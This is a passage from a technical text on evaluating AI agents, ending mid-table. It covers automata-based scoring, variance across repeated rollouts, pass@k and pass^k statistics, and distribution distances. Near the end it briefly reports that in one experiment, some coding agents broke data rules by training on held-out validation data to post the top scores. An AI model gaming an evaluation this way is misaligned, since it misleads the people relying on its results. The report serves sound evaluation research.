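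*Symbolic Register Automata* (D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) combines registers with conditions. A single transition could then require the rover to water the plant it scanned and take 20 to 30 seconds to do so. The paper also provides algorithms for questions such as whether two of these automata accept the same sequences.

Agent evaluations already use rules that compare values. *GroundEval* (2026) describes each task by required checks, permitted evidence and time limits that software can verify without a language model as judge. In one example, an agent uses a document from March 12 to answer a question about March 5. This is an error even if the answer is true, because the document is from after the date in question. A rule can detect the error by comparing the two dates, without a separate symbol for each date.

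### Can a program learn the conditions?

Somebody has to choose the limits in these conditions, and examples alone often don't determine them. Habermehl and Loulergue describe a sample in which the value 0 is acceptable and 100 is not. Any limit between the two would fit the sample. Similarly, if a watering of 25 seconds is good and one of 93 seconds is bad, one of 40 seconds could be either.

Their learning algorithm begins with transitions that accept every value. It splits a transition into two ranges only when good and bad examples would otherwise end in the same state. If all the examples are good, this never happens, so the algorithm never learns a limit. An evaluator who wants to learn how long watering may take therefore needs some rollouts in which watering took too long.

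How easily an automaton can be learned also depends on the type of conditions it uses. Automata whose conditions are ranges can be learned efficiently from suitable examples. For conditions that combine many true-or-false properties, no efficient method of this kind exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Upper and lower limits on a few measured quantities are therefore easier to learn than conditions built from a long list of features such as "arm extended", "valve open" and "user waiting".

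To learn a register automaton by experiment, the learner has to find out which values must match. Suppose it has seen three different values and needs to know how the system reacts to two more. Each new value can equal an earlier one or differ from all of them, which gives 17 cases to test. Three new values give 77 cases, and four give 372. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues reuse what earlier tests revealed to reduce the 17 tests to one in most cases where the learner only has to tell two states apart. An evaluator who already knows that the watered plant must be the scanned one can write the rule by hand and skip these tests.

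### Merging symbols that don't help predict the outcome

An evaluator who already has a large alphabet can shrink it. Cho and colleagues reduced 175 raw commands in the SWE-agent data to seven categories before building their automaton. This first step relied on their own knowledge of what the commands do. They also tested an automatic method, called the information bottleneck, that groups symbols by minimizing

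I(C; A) − β · I(C; Y)

Here A is the original symbol, C is its group and Y is the outcome of the rollout. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours a few large groups, and the second favours groups that help predict success or failure. A higher β gives more weight to prediction. The researchers applied the method twice, first to group the symbols and then to combine the groups into broader phases.

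The table compares a classifier that uses only counts of the original symbols with one that uses the grouping. ATBench is a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs.

| Dataset | Symbols | Groups | Phases | AUROC, symbol counts only | AUROC with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 14 | 6 | 3 | 0.553 | 0.696 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 17 | 6 | 3 | 0.648 | 0.717 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 41 | 6 | 3 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
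| SWE-smith, coding | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| SWE-agent, coding | 21 | 2 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.658 |

The average gain over eight datasets was 0.044. It probably comes from the limited data, since a classifier can estimate the effects of six groups more reliably than those of 41 symbols. The results are for the best settings on each dataset, so the gains might be smaller on new data.

Another comparison in the paper shows that merging too many symbols can make predictions of failure worse. The researchers tried an alphabet that recorded only who had sent each message. On SWE-agent, this alphabet had two symbols and predicted failure about as well as one with 18 (an AUROC of 0.663 against 0.659). Knowing which tool the agent called was useful on the three τ²-bench datasets and one with mobile apps. The coarse alphabet had at most three symbols there, and the usual one raised the AUROC by 0.05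 to 0.20.

The information bottleneck also depends on the outcome labels. If a rollout counts as a success whenever the plant gets its water, gentle and rough movements may predict success equally well. The method could then give both the same symbol, and the sequence would no longer show the cracked stem.

### Learning references from passing rollouts

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, reduce the work of writing reference paths by learning them from 2 to 10 passing runs. Their system, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

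1. It records the sequence of states in each run. For an agent that operates a computer, these are screenshots.
2. It merges screenshots that show the same situation. Image comparison settles the clear cases, and a language model that can read images decides the others. A different timestamp doesn't matter, for example, but a different error message does.
3. It keeps the states that every observed route to a successful end passes through. Compiler theory calls these states dominators.
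4. It passes a new run if all the essential states appear in the right order and the final state is correct. Extra states are allowed.

In the paper's example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in only some passing runs, so the system treats it as optional. The main window and the search dialog appear in every passing run, so the system treats them as essential.

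Sharma and colleagues learned a reference from three passing runs and tested it on 25 others, and it classified all of them correctly (11 passing and 14 failing). They give the accuracy of the agent's own reports of success or failure as 82.2%. That figure is hard to interpret because they count only one false report of success and one false report of failure, which would make 23 of the 25 reports correct, or 92%.

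The test used one artificial fault, a missing editor extension, so it gives little evidence about subtler failures. The system was also much worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. It identified the cause in eight of the 11 runs with the missing extension and in one of the three runs where the agent itself was at fault.

A small number of examples can make an optional step look essential. If a loading screen appears in 80% of correct runs, there is a 51% chance that all three training runs will include it. The system would then mark every correct run without the loading screen as failed. With ten training runs, the chance that all of them include it falls to 11%.

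The opposite error can occur when a task can be done correctly in several ways. Suppose the rover can check a plant with either a camera or a probe, and some passing runs use the camera while others use the probe. Neither check appears in every passing run, so unless the system merges the two, it treats neither as essential and would pass a rover that skips both. It would also pass a rover that makes a harmful extra call, such as opening the valve a second time, provided that the rover ends in the right state.

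### Checking that harmful differences survive

Bands, conditions, merged symbols and learned references all treat some different rollouts as equal. A good mapping removes the differences that don't matter and keeps the ones that do. Zhang and colleagues call a test of both properties two-sided validation. The table uses the example of a rover that should water for 20 to 30 seconds to show why an evaluator needs to test both.

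| What the symbol records | 24 and 26 seconds (both fine) | 25 and 55 seconds (second one harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of seconds | Different | Different |
| No duration | Same | Same |
| Whether the duration is 20 to 30 seconds | Same | Different |

An evaluator who looked only at the middle column would accept the second encoding, which can't detect any harmful duration. Zhang and colleagues proved that however well a mapping performs on harmless examples, it may still erase a harmful difference that nobody tested. In their proof, they take any mapping, leave its results for the harmless examples unchanged, and make one untested harmful case map to the normal result. The score on the harmless examples therefore stays the same.

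They also demonstrated the problem with program code. They moved a function's code into a helper that the original function calls, which should preserve the program's behaviour. To compare work on the two versions, they needed a mapping that undid the change. One mapping discarded the original function and kept only the helper, which is correct if the original function does nothing except call the helper. The other put the helper's code back in place of the call and kept everything around it.

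The mapping that discards the outer function had passed on harmless examples. But when outer functions contained faults that made the programs' tests fail, it erased all eight faults in one set and all eight in a second set from other software projects, so faulty code looked the same as correct code. The mapping that kept the surrounding code preserved every fault in both sets. In another experiment, with renamed variables and reversed branches, mappings that worked perfectly on harmless examples erased 10 of 16 harmful changes, while mappings designed for each type of change kept all 16.

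The second set of eight is stronger evidence than the first, because the researchers fixed the mappings and the tests before they saw the results. They built the first set after a planned test on an agent's own code failed. In that test, the original mapping made the agent's work on both versions look equivalent, but for one of the two projects the mapping had deleted part of that work in all 18 states examined. The researchers also withdrew an earlier result of eight out of eight because four of the tests it relied on didn't exist.

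Passing a two-sided test shows only that a mapping handles the kinds of example in the test. No mapping can pass if the trace lacks a necessary fact. For example, if forty seconds of watering is right for dry soil and harmful for wet soil, the trace must include the soil's moisture.

### Choosing a symbol, a condition or a separate score

These costs suggest a rule for adding a new kind of failure to an evaluation:

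- Add a symbol if the failure depends on whether an event happened or when it came in the order of events, such as another rover emptying the tank.
- Put a condition on a transition if a recorded value must stay within a known limit or agree with an earlier value.
- Keep a separate score if the degree of the fault matters, if there is no agreed limit, or if only a person can judge the result.

The evaluator should then test the choice on pairs of rollouts that should count as equally good and on pairs that should differ. If several options pass, the one that adds the fewest symbols is usually best. The table shows this test applied to the slow, rough and careless rovers, which all had perfect Path-Correctness.

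| Rover | Should count as equally good | Should count as different | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Watering for 24 and 29 seconds | 24 seconds and 40 minutes | Condition |
| Rough | Peak forces of 1.9 and 2.1 newtons | 2.1 and 8 newtons | Separate score |
| Careless | "Plant B, 2 litres" and "Gave 2 litres to B" | "Plant B, 2 litres" and "done" | Condition, plus a separate rating |

For the slow rover, the condition "20 to 30 seconds" passes both parts of the test. A symbol that included the exact duration would wrongly separate the first pair, and one that left it out would fail to separate the second. Duration bands would also pass, but they would multiply the number of symbols in the alphabet.

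For the rough rover, force bands with edges at 2 and 5 newtons would put the two gentle movements in different bands. Scoring each movement by how far its force is below 5 newtons gives the gentle ones 3.1 and 2.9 and the harmful one −3. If some stems are weaker than others and 5 newtons is only a guess, the evaluator can change the limit later without rewriting any reference paths.

For the careless rover, a register automaton can store the plant and the dose from the call to "water" and require the log to contain the same values. It can then reject "done" and still accept both good entries, despite their different wording, provided that the software can reliably find the plant and the dose in the text. An entry such as "B 2.0 OK" would also meet the condition but might confuse the farmer, so the farmer's rating belongs in a separate score.

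## How should an agent be scored when its rollouts differ?

Rollouts of the same task can differ because the agent chooses differently in the same situation, or because the environment responds differently to the same action. The probability of a complete rollout is the product of both kinds of chance over all its steps:

P(rollout) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · T(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent chooses action aₜ, and T is the probability that the environment then returns observation oₜ₊₁. On the farm, π describes how likely the rover is to decide to scan, and T describes how likely its wheel is to slip.

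### Separating the agent's randomness from the environment's

A language model normally draws each token at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that agents still varied at temperature 0, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token is ranked most likely. In one example, two rollouts of a coding task began with the same 93 tokens. The agent then searched a single file in one rollout and a whole directory in the other, and solved the task only in the second.

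Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. The success rate of DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the two programs that ran it. The standard deviation between repeats stayed at 1.0 percentage points.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, also removed the effect of request grouping. They ran agents three times on each task of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. One agent, OpenCUA, succeeded in 25.9% of its rollouts but solved only 18.0% of the tasks all three times. The remaining variation probably came from the computer's responses.

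The researchers tested the environment's influence by changing the desktop in ways that didn't affect the tasks. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three rollouts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The falls for GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 were smaller and not statistically significant. Vague instructions mattered more for GPT-5. When the researchers stated the success criteria explicitly, its share rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the apparent randomness therefore came from requests that an agent could reasonably read in several ways.

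A simulator can separate the two sources if it can replay the same environmental events. The evaluator runs the agent several times with each set of events and splits the variance of the score:

total variance = average variance within a set of events + variance between the averages of the sets

Suppose calm and windy days are equally common, and the rover succeeds on 90% of calm days and 50% of windy ones. Its overall success rate is 70%, with a variance of 0.21. The average variance within each kind of day is 0.17, and the variance between them is 0.04. If the replay fixes everything about the weather and the ground, the agent's choices account for about four fifths of the variance. An evaluator can't repeat a day on a real farm, and so observes only the total variance there.

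Simulated users and hosted models add randomness of their own. In τ-bench, the database and the simulated user's instructions stay the same in every repeat, but the messages from the user and the agent vary. A company that hosts a model may also change the software behind it between rollouts.

### Why a fixed reference path fails

Averaging many rollouts doesn't help if the score for each one is wrong. Suppose the rover's wheel slips on 20% of its trips, and a second "move" always gets it to the plant. A careful rover detects the slip and calls "move" again. A reckless rover continues without checking, so after a slip it scans, opens the valve and waters bare soil.

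If the reference is the usual six-symbol path, the reckless rover always gets a Path-Correctness of 1. After a slip, the careful rover has one extra symbol and gets 1 − 2/14, or 0.857, so its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.857 = 0.971. This wrongly ranks the reckless rover first, and running more rollouts would make the averages more precise without correcting the ranking.

The right next action depends on what happened, so the reference must depend on it too. One way is to include each call's result in its symbol. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), which examines repeated runs of financial agents, defines a detailed path in which each step contains the tool's name, its arguments and a hash of the returned value (a short code that is the same whenever the value is the same). The rover needs only two possible results, "move_arrived" and "move_slipped", rather than exact values.

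The automaton then stays in the state "unlocked" after a slip and moves to "at the plant" only after "move_arrived". The careful rover gets a Path-Correctness of 1 whether or not the wheel slips, because condensation deletes the failed attempt. After a slip, the reckless rover gets 0.833, and four of the five calls remaining in its condensed sequence count as harmful. Over many rollouts, the careful rover now averages 1 and the reckless one 0.967.

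The efficiency score needs the same correction, because CORE computes it before condensation. Against a six-call reference, the careful rover would lose a seventh of that score to bad luck. Its rollout should be compared with the shortest correct one for the same events, which has seven calls.

A conditional reference can also make the score too lenient. If the rover slipped because it drove too fast, the evaluator would be scoring the agent's own mistake as bad luck. The evaluator can detect this by comparing how often different agents slip on the same ground.

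The same problem affects measures of consistency. *DFAH-Bench* calculates the share of repeats that follow the most common path, so three rollouts with three different paths score 1/3. When paths are compared by tool name, the reckless rover scores 1 and the careful one about 0.8. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) links agents' failures to random errors in choosing tools, which accumulate and lead the agent away from a canonical path. When the environment is random, leaving that path may be the correct response, so an evaluator needs to know what the agent had just observed before counting the departure as an error.

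### Ways to summarize many scores

Suppose an evaluator has n scores for one task, each from a separate rollout with a suitable reference. The common summaries are:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by n.
- The median is the middle score when they are in order, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even.
- The q-quantile is the lowest score such that at least a share q of all scores are no higher. The median is roughly the 0.5-quantile.
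- The average of the worst tenth is the mean of the lowest n/10 scores, rounding n/10 up if necessary.

Agent A scores 0.80 in all ten of its rollouts. Agent B scores 0.88 in nine and 0.08 in one. The table also gives results for two possible pass marks.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
| 0.25-quantile | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
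| Average of the worst tenth | 0.80 | 0.08 | A |
| Share of rollouts scoring at least 0.75 | 100% | 90% | A |
| Share of rollouts scoring at least 0.85 | 0% | 90% | B |

The median and the 0.25-quantile would be the same if B's bad rollout had scored 0.60 instead of 0.08. The average of the worst tenth does depend on how bad that rollout was, but with ten rollouts it is just one rollout's score. One bad rollout in ten is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 44%.

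Pass marks make scores easier to count, but here which agent wins depends on the mark chosen. An evaluator should therefore base the mark on what the task requires and set it before seeing the results.

### One success in k attempts, or k successes in a row

If each rollout simply passes or fails, two summaries describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for tasks such as customer service, is the probability that all of them succeed. With c successes in n rollouts of a task, the estimates are

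pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and k is at most n. The second formula counts how many groups of k rollouts contain only successes and divides by the number of all such groups. The first does the same for groups that contain only failures and subtracts the result from 1. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

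An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. With ten rollouts per task, the formula above gives estimates that average 43% over many repetitions of the experiment. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives estimates that average about 55%.

The estimate of pass^k, the probability that k rollouts all succeed, is still unreliable for a single task. With n = 10 rollouts and k = 8, ten successes give an estimate of 100%, nine give 20% and eight give 2%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, as does running many more than k rollouts.

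Pass^k also depends on how failures are spread over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. A user of the second agent can learn which tasks to avoid.

Results from Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, show both effects. They ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed their formal checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. The counts in the paper give these values:

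| k | Pass@k | Pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% |

If every combination had the same 72.5% chance of success, pass^5 would be 20%. It was 46.9% because almost half of the combinations passed every time. The benchmark's overall quality index hardly changed between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, so an average can be stable even when many of the tasks behind it are not.

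An agent's errors also accumulate within a rollout, as labelling errors do in a long sequence. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The best agent tested earned 43.9% of the checkpoint points but completed only 3.8% of the tasks.

### How much do repeated rollouts vary?

In the largest of these studies, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models with two programs for running them and two temperature settings, for a total of twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 rollouts overall.

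The best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with one program. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a useless change could easily see an improvement of two or three points.

The differences on individual tasks were larger. With one program, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a similar gap for an agent that used GPT-5 to operate a computer. It solved about 78% of tasks in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10).

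Newer models' results still vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined results on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. They treated each agent's earliest run on a task as its recorded result and checked whether four more runs gave the same verdict. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were unstable, including 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43.

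On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five rollouts. Unstable tasks with a recorded pass scored lower on average when repeated, while those with a recorded failure tended to score higher, so the overall average hardly changed. Chance would produce this pattern, because some recorded passes are lucky and some recorded failures are unlucky.

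Even five rollouts gave an uncertain measure of stability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 22 of 87 tasks (25.3%) in one set of repeats. In another set, which covered 50 of those tasks, it was unstable on 23 (46.0%), while the researchers had expected about 13.

### When a few rollouts give the wrong ranking

A team choosing an agent for one job may care about its score on that job rather than its pass rate over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result by its AUROC on a million flights that the agents hadn't seen. In the main experiment, they paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

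Results within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When the researchers compared pairings on the same model by averaging three rollouts of each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ with a test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly

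n = 16σ² / δ²

rollouts of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation between rollouts. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that detecting the largest differences they saw between agents on the same model would take between 39 and 113 rollouts of each, depending on the model. These differences come from the same data, so they are only a rough guide for planning a new comparison.

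The formula also applies to a whole benchmark, with σ as the standard deviation between its overall scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical value of 1.5 percentage points, which leads to these requirements for SWE-bench Verified:

| True difference | Repeats of the benchmark per agent | Rollouts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 4,500 |
| 1 point | 36 | 18,000 |

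These repeats show which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the result may not hold for other tasks if the 500 don't represent them well. New tasks are more useful for checking this than a 37th repeat of the old ones.

### Rare failures need many more rollouts

If a failure occurs in a share p of rollouts, the probability of missing it in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the evaluator needs

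n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Measuring a failure's rate takes more rollouts than seeing it once. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 rollouts. Estimating the average score of the worst 1% of rollouts may take more, because only one rollout in a hundred contributes to it.

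By the same calculation, an agent that doesn't fail in ten rollouts could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. In the flight experiment, one pairing broke none of the data rules in 52 rollouts, but its true violation rate could still have been as high as 5.6%.

These numbers assume independent rollouts. Three hundred rollouts on one dry day provide almost no evidence about how the rover performs in mud. If the evaluator knows what triggers a failure, testing under that condition takes far fewer rollouts. Suppose the wheel slips in 5% of rollouts and the rover then mishandles the slip 20% of the time, so the failure rate is 1%. Fourteen rollouts with a deliberate slip have a 95% chance of revealing the failure, compared with 299 ordinary ones. The evaluator still needs to know how often wheels slip in real use to calculate the overall failure rate, and these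 tests will miss failures with other causes.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports safety violations separately from its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. The overall score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

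Consistency also needs to be read alongside the success rate. For a task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

### Getting more from fewer rollouts

The main objection to repeated rollouts is the resources they use. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents up to 45 minutes for each of 107 planning tasks, such as routing and staff scheduling, so one pass can take 80 hours of agent time. The researchers ran 13 of their 14 configurations once and the remaining one three times. The top two passed 35.51% and 34.58% of the tasks, a difference of one task. The researchers also used one run per version when they compared instructions for the same agent, and they called those results descriptive evidence only.

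Some comparisons need fewer rollouts if both agents face the same conditions. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if both agents tend to do well under the same conditions. Suppose each agent's score has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the aim is to detect a difference of 0.05. With separately chosen conditions, this takes about 252 rollouts of each agent. If both face the same tasks and weather and their scores have a correlation of 0.75, 63 pairs are enough.

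Pairing helps less if most of the variation comes from the agents' own choices, because these remain independent. Pairing also requires the simulator to keep the conditions aligned. If slips come from a single list of random numbers, an agent that makes an extra call may shift all later slips. Assigning each slip to a place on the farm prevents this.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two tests that compare results task by task. McNemar's test looks only at tasks that an agent solved every time under one setting but not the other. If b tasks improved and c got worse, the statistic is

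χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 30 improvements and 10 losses, it is 10. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it also registers a change from one success in three to two. When the researchers clarified the instructions for Kimi, the number of tasks it solved every time didn't rise significantly, but its number of successes per task did.

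Evaluators can also save rollouts by concentrating repeats on unstable tasks. In Sonnet's results on the 87 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 between repeats, compared with 0.350 for the unstable tasks. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the estimate of the average success rate is most precise if each task's share is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's success rate. Tasks with success rates of 50%, 90% and 99% would get rollouts in a ratio of roughly 5 to 3 to 1.

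A few early rollouts can't show for certain which tasks are stable. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task passes its first five attempts 59% of the time. If the evaluator stops there and records 100%, the estimate will be too high. To avoid this error, the evaluator can run some new rollouts on every task after the initial ones and use only the new ones for the final estimate.

Stopping hopeless rollouts early saves computation. *DynSTEER* (2026) checks an agent's progress against a graph of milestones that allows different paths, and ends a rollout once the agent can no longer recover. This saved 17.74% of execution steps. Early stopping is suitable for measuring success rates, but an evaluator who wants to know how much harm an agent does after a mistake has to let the rollout continue.

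### Which summary answers which question?

The right summary depends on how people will use the agent and what happens when it fails.

| Question about deployment | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| How much will the agent achieve over many jobs, if good and bad results offset each other? | Mean |
| What result should a user normally expect? | Median |
| What level will 95% of results reach or exceed? | 0.05-quantile |
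| How bad are the bad results? | Average of the worst tenth |
| Can the agent solve the task if it may try k times? | Pass@k |
| Will it succeed on k occasions in a row? | Pass^k |
| How often does it cause serious harm? | Failure rate with an upper limit |

A farm that waters thousands of cheap seedlings could reasonably choose between agents A and B by the mean. For a greenhouse with one irreplaceable plant, the average of the worst tenth of rollouts is more useful, and A does better on that measure.

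The planned use should also determine k. If the rover works alone for eight days between inspections and makes one trip a day, pass^8 is the probability that it gets through the whole period without a failure. Pass@8 would be misleading because it requires only one successful trip, which wouldn't save a plant that the rover flooded on another day.

Pass@k is useful if failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognize a success. Coding often meets both conditions, since a developer can test the programs and discard the bad ones. In the flight experiment, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUROC by 0.0081 over a single attempt, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The improvement was greatest at the bottom of the range, with ten attempts raising the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by 0.0076.

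Before choosing the best attempt, the researchers rejected any that broke the data rules. Only 10 of the 312 attempts did, but they included the seven with the highest scores. Some had trained on data reserved for checking the program. Choosing by score alone would have been especially likely to select an attempt that broke the rules.

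## How can two distributions of sequences be compared?

Means, quantiles and pass^k summarize how well an agent did, but two agents can get the same scores and behave differently. Suppose the automaton accepts rollouts in which the rover checks a plant with either a camera or a probe. An agent that always uses the camera and one that always uses the probe both get a Path-Correctness of 1 every time, so no summary of the scores reveals the difference, which matters to a farmer whose probes wear out. Agents with different faults can also get the same scores. An agent that omits "scan" in 10% of its rollouts and one that omits "log" in 10% both score 0.833 in those rollouts and 1 in the others.

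An evaluator can find such differences by comparing how often each agent produces each sequence. Most methods for this come from process mining, which studies the records organisations keep of business processes such as loan applications and expense claims.

### Probabilities for whole sequences

A stochastic language is a function L that assigns a probability to every possible sequence, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To estimate an agent's stochastic language, the evaluator divides the number of times each sequence occurred by the number of rollouts. If an agent produces the sequence abc in 90 of 100 rollouts and ac in the other ten, then L(abc) = 0.9, L(ac) = 0.1, and L is 0 for every other sequence.

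A finite automaton also defines a stochastic language if every transition has a probability and every state has a probability that the sequence ends there. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities and the ending probability of its last state. Used as a reference, such an automaton specifies which paths are acceptable and how often each should occur.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines a similar distribution over complete trajectories, which include what the agent observed. If two agents work in the same environment, the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under the two agents depends only on the agents' choices, because the environment's probabilities cancel. A sequence of tool calls leaves out the observations, so the environment still affects a comparison of call sequences.

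### Earth mover's distance

Leemans, van der Aalst and colleagues, in *Stochastic Process Mining*, compare stochastic languages by their earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of sand piles, with one pile per sequence, this distance is the least work that turns one set into the other. Work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it moves. In symbols, the distance is the smallest possible value of

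Σ m(s, t) · d(s, t)

where m(s, t) is the probability moved from sequence s to sequence t, and d(s, t) is the distance between them. Leemans and colleagues use the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, as Qian and colleagues did for single rollouts in CostBench.

Suppose agent X produces abc in 90% of its rollouts and ac in 10%, while agent Y produces abc in 50% and acb in 50%. This is the cheapest way to turn X's distribution into Y's:

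| From | To | Probability moved | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | abc | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| abc | acb | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.267 |
| ac | acb | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.033 |

The total is 0.30. Moving ac to abc would also add 1/3 per unit of probability, but 0.5 would then have to move from abc to acb, raising the total to 0.367. The table also shows where the agents differ. Most of the total comes from the swapped order of b and c. As with alignments of single sequences, several plans may tie for the lowest total, so an evaluator shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any one of them.

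Leemans and colleagues use a four-step process to show why a comparison should include probabilities. One step is b in 98% of cases and c in 2%. They invented two logs, the first containing only sequences with b and the second only sequences with c. Four older measures each gave the two logs identical scores because the process allows every sequence in both. The earth mover's distance, which accounts for probabilities, is 0.005 between the process and the first log and 0.245 between the process and the second.

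The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the distributions are identical. It can be 1 even if the two sides have symbols in common, although the paper states otherwise. For example, turning the sequence ab into ba takes two edits, so their distance is 2/2 = 1.

*Enjoy the Silence* (2023) uses a simpler version in which the distance between any two different sequences is 1. The distance between X and Y is then 0.50 because half of the probability has to move. This version is easier to calculate, but it places a rover that omits its log entry as far from the reference as one that does something completely different.

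Two batches of rollouts from the same agent can also differ by chance. If an agent produces abc and acb equally often, the average distance between two batches is 0.12 with ten rollouts in each and 0.012 with a thousand in each. Before concluding that two agents differ, an evaluator should check how far apart two batches from the same agent are.

### What the truncated and restricted versions leave out

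If the rover may retry "move" after every slip, its automaton contains a loop and allows infinitely many sequences. A program can't list them all, so it has to approximate the distance.

The truncated version lists sequences only until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 80%. It assigns the probability of the remaining, mostly rare sequences to the listed ones in the way that minimizes the distance. In an example from Leemans and colleagues, a log contains the sequence a once and aa three times, while the automaton produces a with probability 1/2, aa with 1/4, aaa with 1/8 and so on. The exact similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, is 0.761. Listing only a gives 0.625, and adding aa gives 0.875, so truncation can make the similarity too low or too high. With six sequences, which cover 98% of the probability, the error is about 0.01.

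The restricted version, from *A framework for optimisation based stochastic process discovery* (Cry, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), keeps only the sequences that occur in the log and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If X's rollouts are the log, only abc remains of Y's sequences, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The distance falls from 0.30 to 0.033. The calculation leaves out the half of Y's rollouts in which Y does something X never did, which is probably what an evaluator most wants to know about.

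Cry and colleagues were fitting an automaton's probabilities to a log, which requires repeating the calculation many times. Even the restricted version took about 8 seconds each time on a log with 1,511 distinct sequences. An evaluator comparing two batches of rollouts needs neither approximation, because each batch contains a finite number of sequences.

### Entropic relevance

Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2020), in *An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining*, score an automaton by the number of bits needed to describe the observed sequences with its help. A sequence with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a likely sequence takes few. A sequence that the automaton doesn't allow has a probability of 0 and would take infinitely many bits. For these, a background code spells out the symbols one by one, using

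(k + 1) · log₂(m + 1)

bits for a sequence of k symbols from an alphabet of m. The extra symbol marks the end. Entropic relevance is the average number of bits per sequence, plus the cost of recording which of the two codes applies. If the automaton allows a share ρ of the observed sequences, that cost is −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). Lower totals are better.

The table applies the formula to agents X and Y, using each one's distribution as the model in turn.

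| Model | Observed sequences | Bits per sequence |
|---|---|---|
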